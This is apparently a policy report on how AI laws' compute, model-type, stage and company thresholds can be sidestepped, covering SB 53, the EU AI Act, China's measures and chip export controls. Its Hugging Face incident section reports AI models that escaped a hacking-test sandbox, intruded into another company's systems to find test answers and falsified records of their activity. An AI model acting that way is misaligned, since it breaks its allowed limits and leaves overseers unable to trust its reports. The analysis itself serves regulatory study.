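Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller, selected set of data. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer who has a model below the compute threshold and wants a better one. Training the better model from scratch would exceed the threshold, but fine-tuning the old one might not if officials count only the new computation. The 2023 US executive order left it unclear whether the original training would count too.

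Counting every small round of fine-tuning would burden many harmless projects, because fine-tuning usually refines abilities a model already has. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning made a statistically significant difference, of about 2%, once it used 14.4% as much compute as the original training. They therefore proposed counting it above 15%. Under that rule, a model trained with just under 10^26 FLOP could reach at most about 1.15 × 10^26 before the extra compute counted, which is a small increase in FLOP.

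Extra training that falls below the 15% threshold may still add significantly to a model's abilities. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was probably its earlier model GPT-4o with extra training in step-by-step reasoning. Epoch AI reports that scores rose from 48% to 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. Part of the gain came from letting the model reason for longer before answering. Epoch AI thinks the extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's original compute, so the 15% rule would probably not have counted it.

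Even a law that counts all of this computation gives every operation equal weight, although reasoning training adds far more ability per operation than pretraining, the initial stage of training on large amounts of text. Pretraining accounted for 90–99% of the total when legislators drafted the AI Act. In 2025, however, Epoch AI estimated that reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- or fivefold a year for pretraining. Models trained with the same total computation can therefore now differ greatly in ability.

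In distillation, a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher", which raises the question of whether to count the teacher's compute too. An early student, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and needed only 3% of the computation. Meta distilled its two smaller Llama 4 models from a much larger one. Epoch AI notes that rules typically count only the compute used to train the student. Pistillo and Villalobos group distillation with kickstarting and reincarnation, two methods that also use an older model to give a new one a head start. They estimate that such reuse can cut training compute by a factor of up to about ten.

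Developers also use models to write training data for other models. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic data took about a quarter as much computation as pretraining. The EU counts this computation, but the American executive order did not. It is getting harder to define what counts as generating data, because developers now also have models filter existing data or build practice environments with their own tasks and scoring rules. Reward models, which grade another model's answers while it learns, also use compute, and according to Epoch AI no existing rule counts it.

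In model expansion, a developer adds parameters to a trained model and continues training it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves between 20% and 76% of the compute. They warn that all these estimates come from experiments run for other purposes. As a rough guide, the table applies them to a model that would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train from scratch.

| Method | New training compute | Above California's threshold? | Above the EU's? |
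|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Expansion, 20% saving | 9.6 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| Expansion, 76% saving | 2.9 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| Reuse, tenfold saving | 1.2 × 10^25 | No | Yes, narrowly |

The answers in the last two columns assume officials count only the new computation. If they also count the original model's training, the gap for expansion mostly disappears.

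### Spending more compute when the model runs

Inference compute is a bigger problem for these rules, because even careful accounting of training compute leaves it out. A developer can improve a model's answers by having it reason for longer, or by having it answer the same question many times and keeping the best attempt. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU AI Act, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and finds that none of them attaches any duty to inference.

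Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute usually makes up for about 100 times less training compute. In mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute. In a similar example from Ansari, heavy inference lets a model trained with 10^24 FLOP match one trained with 10^26.

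Making up for less training with more inference takes much more compute per answer, which limits who would want to do it. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Suppose a developer trains a 41-billion-parameter model with 10^24 FLOP and compensates with 1,000 times the usual inference. If a normal answer takes 10,000 tokens, each answer with the extra inference takes about 8 × 10^17 FLOP, or 100 times as much as a normal answer from the 400-billion-parameter model. The developer has saved about 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP in training, which is enough for nearly 120 million answers with the extra inference.

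A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could get through that many in a day, so this method is poorly suited to a mass-market product. But it works well for getting a few thousand very strong answers, which may be all that a research team or someone planning an attack needs. The high price of inference is therefore a weaker safeguard against misuse than against ordinary commercial use of the method.

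Tools have a similar effect. Anthropic's Claude Code gives a model access to a programming environment, which makes it a much better programmer with no additional training. A rule based on training compute treats the model the same with or without these tools.

Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules when a model runs, and found that fifteen rely on technology that commercial providers already use. None was adequate against a determined state that runs its own models. The methods are also harder to apply when people run compressed models on their own computers.

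### Dividing a training run

A developer could also split one training run among several smaller computing clusters, so that none looks large enough to attract attention. One proposed countermeasure is to count all the compute used to train a model, wherever it is located. Another is to require cloud companies to identify their large customers and record what they use.

### Anthropic's disclosure

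The strongest evidence that the 10^26 threshold is out of date is a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. On 4 December 2026 he said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some had used considerably less, and some had advanced the frontier of AI ability. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and not only to more compute.

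backslashN, a pseudonymous member of the forum LessWrong, wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the total includes the later stages of training as well as pretraining. Another member, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the word "most" means Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

If so, SB 53 still covers Anthropic as a company. The law applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, according to the National Law Review. But it requires a transparency report only for a new or substantially modified frontier model, so a Claude model below the threshold does not trigger one. McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had also left an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face outside the rules.

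Developers have also begun to publish their models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. In November 2026, OpenAI released figures for its models since GPT-3.5. Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his own company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Loss has fallen over time at both companies.

A company can lower its loss with more compute as well as with better methods, so a falling loss does not show how fast efficiency is improving. As Kaplan explains, loss also leaves out any gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems and write code. The yearly tripling in the example above is therefore still an assumption.

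### Avoidance or an outdated proxy?

Developers would want to use less training compute even without a law, because halving it saves a great deal of money. Similarly, they use distillation mainly because small models are faster and cheaper to run. So none of this shows that Anthropic kept its models small to escape California's law, and the law has probably pushed very little activity outside its scope.

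If developers were avoiding the threshold, their models should cluster just below 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish's remark that some models used considerably less compute suggests otherwise, though a proper test would need figures from several developers.

The effect on coverage is similar in both cases, but the remedies differ. A legislature can counter avoidance by tightening its definitions so that a change of method no longer changes the legal result. An outdated proxy needs a new figure and regular updates after that. Epoch AI doubts that updates will be enough. They would work if more efficient pretraining were the only change, but developers are also moving compute into new stages whose effect on ability nobody can yet measure well.

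Avoidance may also be rare so far because the duties are light. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and report information. A treaty that banned training above 10^26 FLOP would give them a far stronger reason to use every method described above, all of which they have already developed for commercial reasons. Their behaviour today is therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to a strict limit adopted in a crisis.

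Such a treaty would also be harder to verify. backslashN worries that many proposals for international agreements depend on monitoring every computing cluster big enough to train a dangerous model. A chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of its peak, completes about 3.5 × 10^19 operations in a day. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 32,000 such chips, while 10^25 takes about 3,200. Far more organisations can get 3,200 chips than 32,000, so inspectors would have many more sites to find and check.

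### Counting more of the compute

Defenders of compute thresholds see them as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. Epoch AI still expects the most advanced abilities to appear where developers use the most compute. Ansari, who is more critical, also thinks thresholds are necessary and useful for screening, but not sufficient.

A filter can reasonably catch some harmless models if developers can quickly show that they are harmless, but it can't do much about models it misses. This favours a low threshold with light initial duties, and the EU's rebuttable presumption comes closer to that than California's fixed definition. Anthropic's disclosure makes 10^26 hard to defend as a filter, since models that advanced the frontier were trained with less compute than that. It weakens the case for 10^25 much less, though McCandlish did not say how far below 10^26 the smallest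 of these models were.

Better rules for counting compute would close some of the gaps. SB 53's definition, in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, counts compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes as well as for the original training run. The executive order left open whether to count that later compute. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. It would have covered anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune a model that the bill already covered.

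Pistillo and Villalobos propose that when a method saves training compute, regulators add the saving back to the model's total. If distillation cut training compute by a factor of ten, regulators would treat a student model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP as if it had used 1.2 × 10^26. This addresses the problem directly, but it depends on estimates of the saving, and developers would dispute every estimate.

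Counting the actual compute avoids those estimates but raises a different problem. Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and uses it to train ten student models, each with another 10^25 FLOP of its own.

- If only its own training counts, each student has 10^25 FLOP.
- If each student also carries a tenth of the teacher's compute, it has 3 × 10^25.
- If each carries all of the teacher's compute, it has 2.1 × 10^26.

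California would cover the students only under the last method, which would also cover a tiny student with little of the teacher's ability. There is no neutral way to choose a method, because the compute was used once and helped to produce all ten.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), by Stephen Casper and co-authors, proposes seven accounting principles. They are meant to leave little room for gaming and to be applied consistently across companies and countries. They are also meant to avoid discouraging safety work, which could happen if all the compute used to make a model safer counted toward the threshold. According to Ansari, the most technically detailed defence of the approach is a framework by Erben and colleagues for defining, measuring and updating the EU's threshold. But it covers only training and leaves enforcement at the inference stage as an open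 problem.

An early draft of SB 1047 tried to account for gains in training efficiency by covering any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. The threshold would have stayed at the same level of ability as the compute needed to reach it fell. The legislature replaced this wording with a plain figure before it passed the bill. The draft wording would have stayed effective for longer, but developers would have had to predict a model's performance before training it, and outsiders would have had trouble checking the prediction.

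### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic supported SB 53, including its threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which the company called a starting point. According to IT之家, Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that lawmakers lower the threshold to 10^25 for models from large AI developers. In October, *Politico* published a confidential draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft also classed models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models.

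David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the draft the next day. He wrote that some of its ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). He returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, the proposed figure is about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models. Sacks argued that compliance costs would burden small firms and independent developers more, and so help the established laboratories.

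He is right that a fixed figure covers more companies as compute gets cheaper, and that compliance costs don't shrink in proportion to a company's size. How much this matters depends on what else the bill requires. If the bill applied only to large developers, as in the recommendation McCandlish described, a startup would be exempt until it grew.

The comparison with 10^27 is weaker because it assumes that a model trained with a hundredth of the compute is far less capable than frontier models. McCandlish disclosed four days later that some models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, which is less than ten times the proposed threshold. This counts against the assumption. Both figures can be correct, since the largest models may well use 10^27 FLOP while others achieve nearly as much with far less.

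Sacks and Anthropic also seem to mean different things by "frontier". Sacks treats it as a ranking, so a model leaves the frontier when better ones appear. Anthropic's position makes more sense if the danger lies in an absolute level of ability. A model that can help somebody make a biological weapon is just as useful for that two years later, when it is no longer among the best and costs a tenth as much to train. Absolute ability therefore seems the better standard for a law about catastrophic misuse, though the ranking matters more if the aim is early warning of abilities nobody has seen before.

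McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between 10^25 and 10^26. This partly answers the suspicion that Anthropic wants to burden its competitors. It doesn't fully answer Sacks, since a large company can have more models covered and still afford the cost more easily.

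Safety advocates criticized the same draft as too weak. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would let the government block a model only by persuading a federal court that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of a major catastrophe, and it set no standards for the outside evaluators who would check models. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws. A lower threshold would do little for safety if it triggered such limited duties and powers.

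In November, California published recommendations that include baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Such standards would make the threshold less important. The Department of Technology's first report on whether to change the definitions is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

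## How could a limit on model type or stage be sidestepped?

A compute threshold is only one part of the definition of a covered model. Most AI laws also have a type rule, which limits the law to one kind of model, such as "general-purpose" or "foundation" models. Many also have a stage rule, which starts the legal duties at a particular point, usually when the developer releases or sells the model. Developers can then move to a kind of model that the law leaves out, or keep their work in a stage before the duties begin.

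### Definitions in three laws

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models. To count as one, a model must show "significant generality" and be able to "competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks", according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. The duties begin when a developer places the model on the EU market. The law firm Freshfields says this means making it available there for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity", even if nobody pays for it.

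The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) regulates foundation models that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. It defines a foundation model as one that is "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". Under the bill, making a model available to a third party counts as deploying it, unless the third party gets it mainly to help develop or evaluate it.

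China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover any technology that can generate text, images, audio, video or similar content, regardless of the model's size or generality. They apply only when somebody uses the technology to provide services "to the public" in mainland China. The Measures expressly exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. The April 2023 draft had no such exemption.

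| Law | Type of model | When duties begin | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose | First supply on the EU market | Narrow models, research before release, some internal use |
| California SB 53 | Foundation, above 10^26 FLOP | Some during internal use, others at deployment | Narrow models and smaller general ones |
| China's 2023 measures | Anything that generates content | Service to the public in mainland China | Research, internal use, services offered only abroad |

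China's measures therefore cover the most types of model but begin to apply at the latest stage. A Chinese company could train a very dangerous model and use it internally for years without being subject to them, though other Chinese laws might still apply.

### Narrow models

*What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* reproduces three of the European Commission's examples of models too narrow to count as general-purpose: one trained only to transcribe speech, one trained only to play chess or video games, and one trained only to simulate the weather or other physical systems. Each took 10^24 FLOP to train, ten times the amount the Commission normally treats as a sign of a general-purpose model. A model can therefore exceed that amount and still not count as general-purpose if its purpose is narrow.

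Exempting a chess program doesn't reduce safety. The exemption would matter more if a developer could present a general model as a narrow one. This looks difficult under the EU definition, which depends on what the model can do, but may be easier under California's, which depends partly on what the developer designed it to do. A company that trained a model on a broad range of data but intended it only for writing software could argue that the model was not "designed for generality of output". The argument is weak, because a strong programming model can usually do many other things, but if it succeeded, the exempted model might be very good at hacking.

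Biological models are a harder case. These learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and researchers use them to predict the effects of mutations or to design new molecules. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Its training compute was therefore about

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

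Evo 2 was trained with about a fifth of the computing power set as the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and a fiftieth of California's threshold. California's law, SB 53, is meant to address catastrophic risks that include helping someone make a biological weapon, but a model like Evo 2 is far too small to be covered. It probably isn't general-purpose in the EU's sense either, since a model of DNA is more like the weather model the Commission gives as an example of one that isn't general-purpose than like a chatbot.

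American officials had noticed this gap by 2023. That year's executive order, since revoked, set a general reporting threshold and a separate one for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The separate threshold was 10^23 FLOP, a thousand times lower than the general one. Evo 2 would have exceeded the lower threshold more than twentyfold.

Little of this is displacement, because biologists build these models to do biology and would build them under any AI law. Some developers also take precautions that no law requires. The Evo 2 team, for example, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. But a strict limit on general models alone would make narrow ones more attractive to anyone interested in the dangerous uses of biology, and a university can afford to train them.

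### Systems built from several models

Suppose a company trains four specialist models, for programming, chemistry, planning and research, with 4 × 10^25 FLOP each. It adds a small program that sends each task to the right specialist and combines the answers. Together the four models took 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, but none exceeds California's threshold. All four exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, though the chemistry model might be too narrow to count.

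The EU Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which combines a model with other components such as a user interface. Its systemic-risk duties apply to models, so it isn't clear that a regulator could add the four together. SB 53 makes no such distinction and defines an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system", so California could argue that the whole assembly is one model. The company would reply that the law counts computing for "the original training run", in the singular, and a court would have to decide.

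A drawback is that no specialist model benefits from what the others learned in training. But developers already connect models for commercial reasons, and the combined systems have abilities that no single model in them has.

California's rule on reporting incidents is harder to sidestep this way than its compute threshold. The rule applies to an incident "pertaining to one or more" of a developer's frontier models, so an incident involving a group of models is covered if it is serious enough and at least one of the models is large enough.

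### Open-weight models

Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) describes the EU Act's exemptions for open-source models as limited. A developer that publishes its model under a free and open licence doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and it loses the exemption if the model poses systemic risk.

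The exemption for open-weight models is a weak incentive to publish weights. A developer would be giving its product away to avoid some paperwork, and the developers of the most capable models couldn't use the exemption anyway. SB 53 has no such exemption, and publishing the weights counts as deployment because it lets third parties use, modify and copy the model.

An exemption in a stricter agreement would be more dangerous. If a treaty required safeguards on models sold as a service but exempted open-weight models, anyone could download an open-weight model and remove any safeguards its developer had added. Open-weight models would then be easier to offer and more harmful than models sold as a service, so the displacement ratio (*d*) and the relative harm of displaced activity (*h*) could both be high.

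### What SB 53 requires before release

Stage rules leave a period in which only the developer uses a finished model. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies autonomous AI research as one of the most consequential uses of models in this period, because a company can use its best current model to help build the next one before anyone outside the company knows what the current one can do.

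SB 53 covers more of this period than its critics sometimes suggest.

| Duty under SB 53 | Model used only internally | Deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework* | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use* | Yes | Yes, if internal use continues |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report on the model | No | Yes |

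*Large developers only.

The summaries are confidential and normally go to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, although a developer can propose another "reasonable schedule". Keeping a model internal therefore mostly reduces what the public learns. The state still receives the developer's own account of the risk, but the law doesn't require anyone outside the company to check it.

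### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack. Some of the models broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, they were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. It announced the intrusion on 16 July, days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

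Most accounts mention two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Bloomberg counted three. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that OpenAI's later technical report attributed "the broadest confirmed role" to an "internal-only research model".

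SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. People have given three explanations of why it didn't. One is that the models were still in testing. Another, from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, is that the law relies on the 10^26 threshold. KQED's explanation is that the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes safety evaluations.

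The law's definition of a critical safety incident has four parts:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, if it results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury;
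- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Nobody died or was injured, and nobody has suggested damage near $1 billion, so the first three don't apply. There is a better case for the deception clause. Mission Local reports that outside investigators found OpenAI's agents had falsified some records of their own activity. The clause exempts only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception, so KQED's description of the exception seems too broad. The state could have argued that the clause applied, but it would have had to show that the incident made a catastrophe materially more likely.

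The result isn't explained by the models being in testing, because the duty to report applies to a developer's frontier models whether or not it has deployed them. The state's reporting form must also ask whether an incident involved internal use. A narrower gap exists for models still in training. If a developer plans a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the model passes the threshold of 10^26 only halfway through, so on a literal reading an incident before then doesn't involve a frontier model.

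McCandlish's explanation may also be right. If none of the models took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, no incident involving them would have been reportable, however much harm it did. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but doesn't require it. But the harm test would probably have excluded this incident even without a compute threshold. The law's whistleblower section, in the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107*, defines a critical safety incident for foundation models of any size. It would have been almost as hard to fit the Hugging Face hack under that definition, because a loss of control still has to cause death or injury to count.

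### Was the gap deliberate?

California's emergency office told Mission Local that lawmakers never meant SB 53 to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents. That is reasonable, since the office would have trouble finding the important incidents if companies reported every minor breach.

But the law is also supposed to produce evidence for later policy. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe this as the law's answer to a dilemma in which governments may adopt bad policies if they act early or act too late if they wait. A failure that injures nobody is very useful for that purpose, but a harm test excludes it. They conclude that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

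The public learned of this incident because both companies chose to disclose it. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed incidents of their own. But Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident, involving a German website, that nobody had disclosed. As KQED points out, other developers' silence doesn't show that their models have never broken out.

Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, *SB 1047*, which Newsom vetoed, would have covered the hack. The bill's main prohibition was on uses of a model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It might not have applied, because it exempted uses exclusively related to "training or reasonable evaluation", and OpenAI could have called its test a reasonable evaluation. Wiener's case is stronger on the bill's other requirements, which included annual outside audits from January 2026 and the ability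 to shut a model down. Auditors might have found weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment before July.

### OpenAI's request

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. It proposed requiring developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to protect their systems better throughout development. The law already requires developers to report critical incidents in testing, but it doesn't specifically require them to watch for such incidents.

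According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI's request had in mind incidents in which a model could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. That definition closely matches the Hugging Face hack, but it would exclude a model that sabotaged OpenAI's own safety research, or deceived its staff, without affecting another company. Crisis rules often have this weakness because the people who write them start from the incident they have just seen.

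Another suspicion is that OpenAI wanted to burden its competitors. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the proposal could create a "moat" around established developers, but that the protections might be needed anyway (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company already paying for safeguards has a commercial reason to want its competitors to pay too, but this is a weak argument against the safeguards.

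### Do stage rules keep models internal for longer?

In principle, a rule that imposes expensive duties on release but not on internal use should give developers a reason to delay release. The rule may also delay release when a developer isn't trying to avoid it. Suppose a developer normally releases each model a month after finishing it, and a new law adds a three-month government review before release. The developer's staff would then have the model for four months before the public, and could spend the extra three using it to build the next one.

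Whether this is harmful depends on the risk. A model that stays inside the company is harder for criminals to misuse, so *h* may be low for that risk. For loss of control, *h* could be above 1, because fewer outsiders study the model and its developer may run it with fewer safeguards. For example, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, to measure their ability accurately.

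There is some evidence that rules delay releases. When Google expanded access to its chatbot Bard to most of the world in 2023, it left out the EU, then launched there two months later after talks with the Irish data protection regulator. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal Llama model, which could process images as well as text, from the EU because of what it called an unpredictable regulatory environment. But both companies released their models elsewhere rather than keeping them internal, and the main obstacle was privacy law.

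In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped some internal work on its model Astra until it had better security controls, and that it had paused another unreleased model after it escaped a test environment. Neither pause was made to avoid a safety law. A company that delayed a release for that reason would have little reason to announce it, so the lack of such announcements isn't strong evidence that it doesn't happen.

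Developers' incentives are better evidence, and current law gives them little reason to keep a model internal. SB 53 lets a developer meet the transparency requirement with the system card (a document on a model's abilities and risks) that large developers usually publish anyway. Few companies would give up the revenue from a new model to avoid publishing one. A crisis agreement that banned the release of models above some level of ability, but allowed companies to keep training and using them, would create a much stronger incentive, because internal use would be the only way to benefit from an expensive model. The 1963 treaty similarly left underground tests as the only way to try out a warhead.

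### Could the EU Act apply to unreleased models?

Andrš warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are outside the AI Act. The argument depends on what counts as placing a model on the market. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the Commission's examples include a model that a company uses for internal work, if that work is essential to something it supplies to others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

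A model that writes training data for a commercial chatbot, or does much of the programming for it, could well meet that description. A research model that has only been used in a hacking test probably doesn't, at least until the company uses the results in a product.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, finds four ways to read the Act's provisions on scope as covering internal deployment, and tests them against the Act's exceptions. One exception covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Another, which Pistillo treats as especially complex, covers models developed solely for scientific research. The word "solely" should prevent a company from using the second exception if it also uses its research model to improve its products. The first exception is harder to rule out, because a company can describe nearly everything it does with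 an unreleased model as development.

The Act also refers to the EU market, and a model that only employees in San Francisco use is not obviously on that market, even if it helped build a product that Europeans buy.

The Commission also considers that a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, so the duties can cover work done long before release. This helps regulators most with models that eventually reach the market, but it doesn't settle whether the duties cover one that never does.

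### California's proposals

California has chosen to rewrite its rules rather than interpret the existing ones more broadly. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations that the Governor of California announced in November would require independent testing "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment", widen incident reporting, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

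Testing at every stage would remove most of the advantage of keeping a model internal. Wider incident reporting matters more for cases like the Hugging Face hack, because a law that covered every stage but kept the current harm test would probably still not have applied to it.

The recommendations also include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The cap has to apply to internal use, because a company could go through several generations of models this way before releasing any. It would also need a new definition of what it covers, and that boundary would be hard to draw when AI already writes much of a developer's code but people still approve the results.

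None of this is law yet, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

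## How could a limit on named companies or countries be sidestepped?

Every AI limit has to define who must obey it, as well as which models it covers. A treaty binds the countries that sign it, an export control names the buyers who need a licence, and a domestic law may apply only to firms above a certain revenue. Anyone who isn't covered can carry on, as France and China did when they tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere after 1963. Those who are covered may also be able to pass the work to someone who isn't.

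| The rule applies to | Example | Who stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that sign | A possible US-China limit | Developers everywhere else |
| Listed companies | The US Entity List | Subsidiaries and new firms that nobody has listed |
| Firms above a revenue line | SB 53, the RAISE Act | Well-funded firms with few sales |
| Buyers from a named country | US chip controls | For years, customers who rented chips abroad |

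### The $500 million line

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue to identify large developers. In California, smaller developers of frontier models are exempt from the requirements for a safety framework and summaries of internal risk, but they must still meet the law's other duties.

Revenue is a reasonable proxy for a company's ability to pay for compliance but a poor one for the danger it poses, because a company can raise billions from investors and train a very large model before it sells anything. Suppose a company raises $3 billion in 2026 and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP that year, but has no revenue until 2027, when it takes in $900 million. SB 53 counts revenue from the previous calendar year, so the company becomes a large developer only in 2028, more than a year after it trained the model.

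Moving the training into a subsidiary with no sales wouldn't help an established company, because California adds together the revenue of a developer and its affiliates. But an affiliate has to be under common control, so if a rich technology company holds a minority stake in a young laboratory and doesn't control it, the investor's revenue doesn't count toward the laboratory's.

Few founders would turn down customers to avoid writing a safety framework, so the revenue threshold probably pushes very little activity outside the rules. Its weakness is that it never covered some developers. But a crisis law that banned large training runs only for companies above the threshold would give investors a strong reason to fund new companies below it.

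### Chips designed to fit the limits

American export controls on AI chips are the best-documented case of an AI rule being sidestepped. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The controls are meant to stop companies based in China from getting the compute they need for frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

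Most chips are harmless, so BIS needed a way to decide which ones to restrict. Its measure, now called total processing performance (TPP), is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip works on. Nvidia's A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992.

The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it reached both a processing performance of 4,800 and a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. The second limit made some technical sense, because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But it also meant that a chip with any processing performance was legal if it exchanged data more slowly than the limit.

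Nvidia had a legal version of the A100 on sale within months. It permanently disabled some of the links on A100 chips without changing their processing power, as Gregory Allen explained in testimony to Congress. The resulting A800 exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*. In March 2023 Nvidia did the same with its newer H100, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Prepares H800 Adaptation of H100 GPU for the Chinese Market* (2023).

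| Chip | Sales to China | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Restricted from October 2022 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | Restricted from October 2022 | 15,824 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | March to October 2023 | 15,824 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | From early 2024, barred for about three months in 2025 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |
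| H200 | Approved in December 2025 | 15,824 | 900 | 4.8 |

The H800 had more than three times the rule's threshold for processing performance, and Nvidia could sell it freely. Slower links make a large training run less efficient, but engineers can reorganise the work so that the chips exchange less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this well. Its V3 and R1 models, which surprised American policymakers in early 2025, were produced mostly with H800 and H20 chips, according to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, even though the H800 had been on the market for less than seven months.

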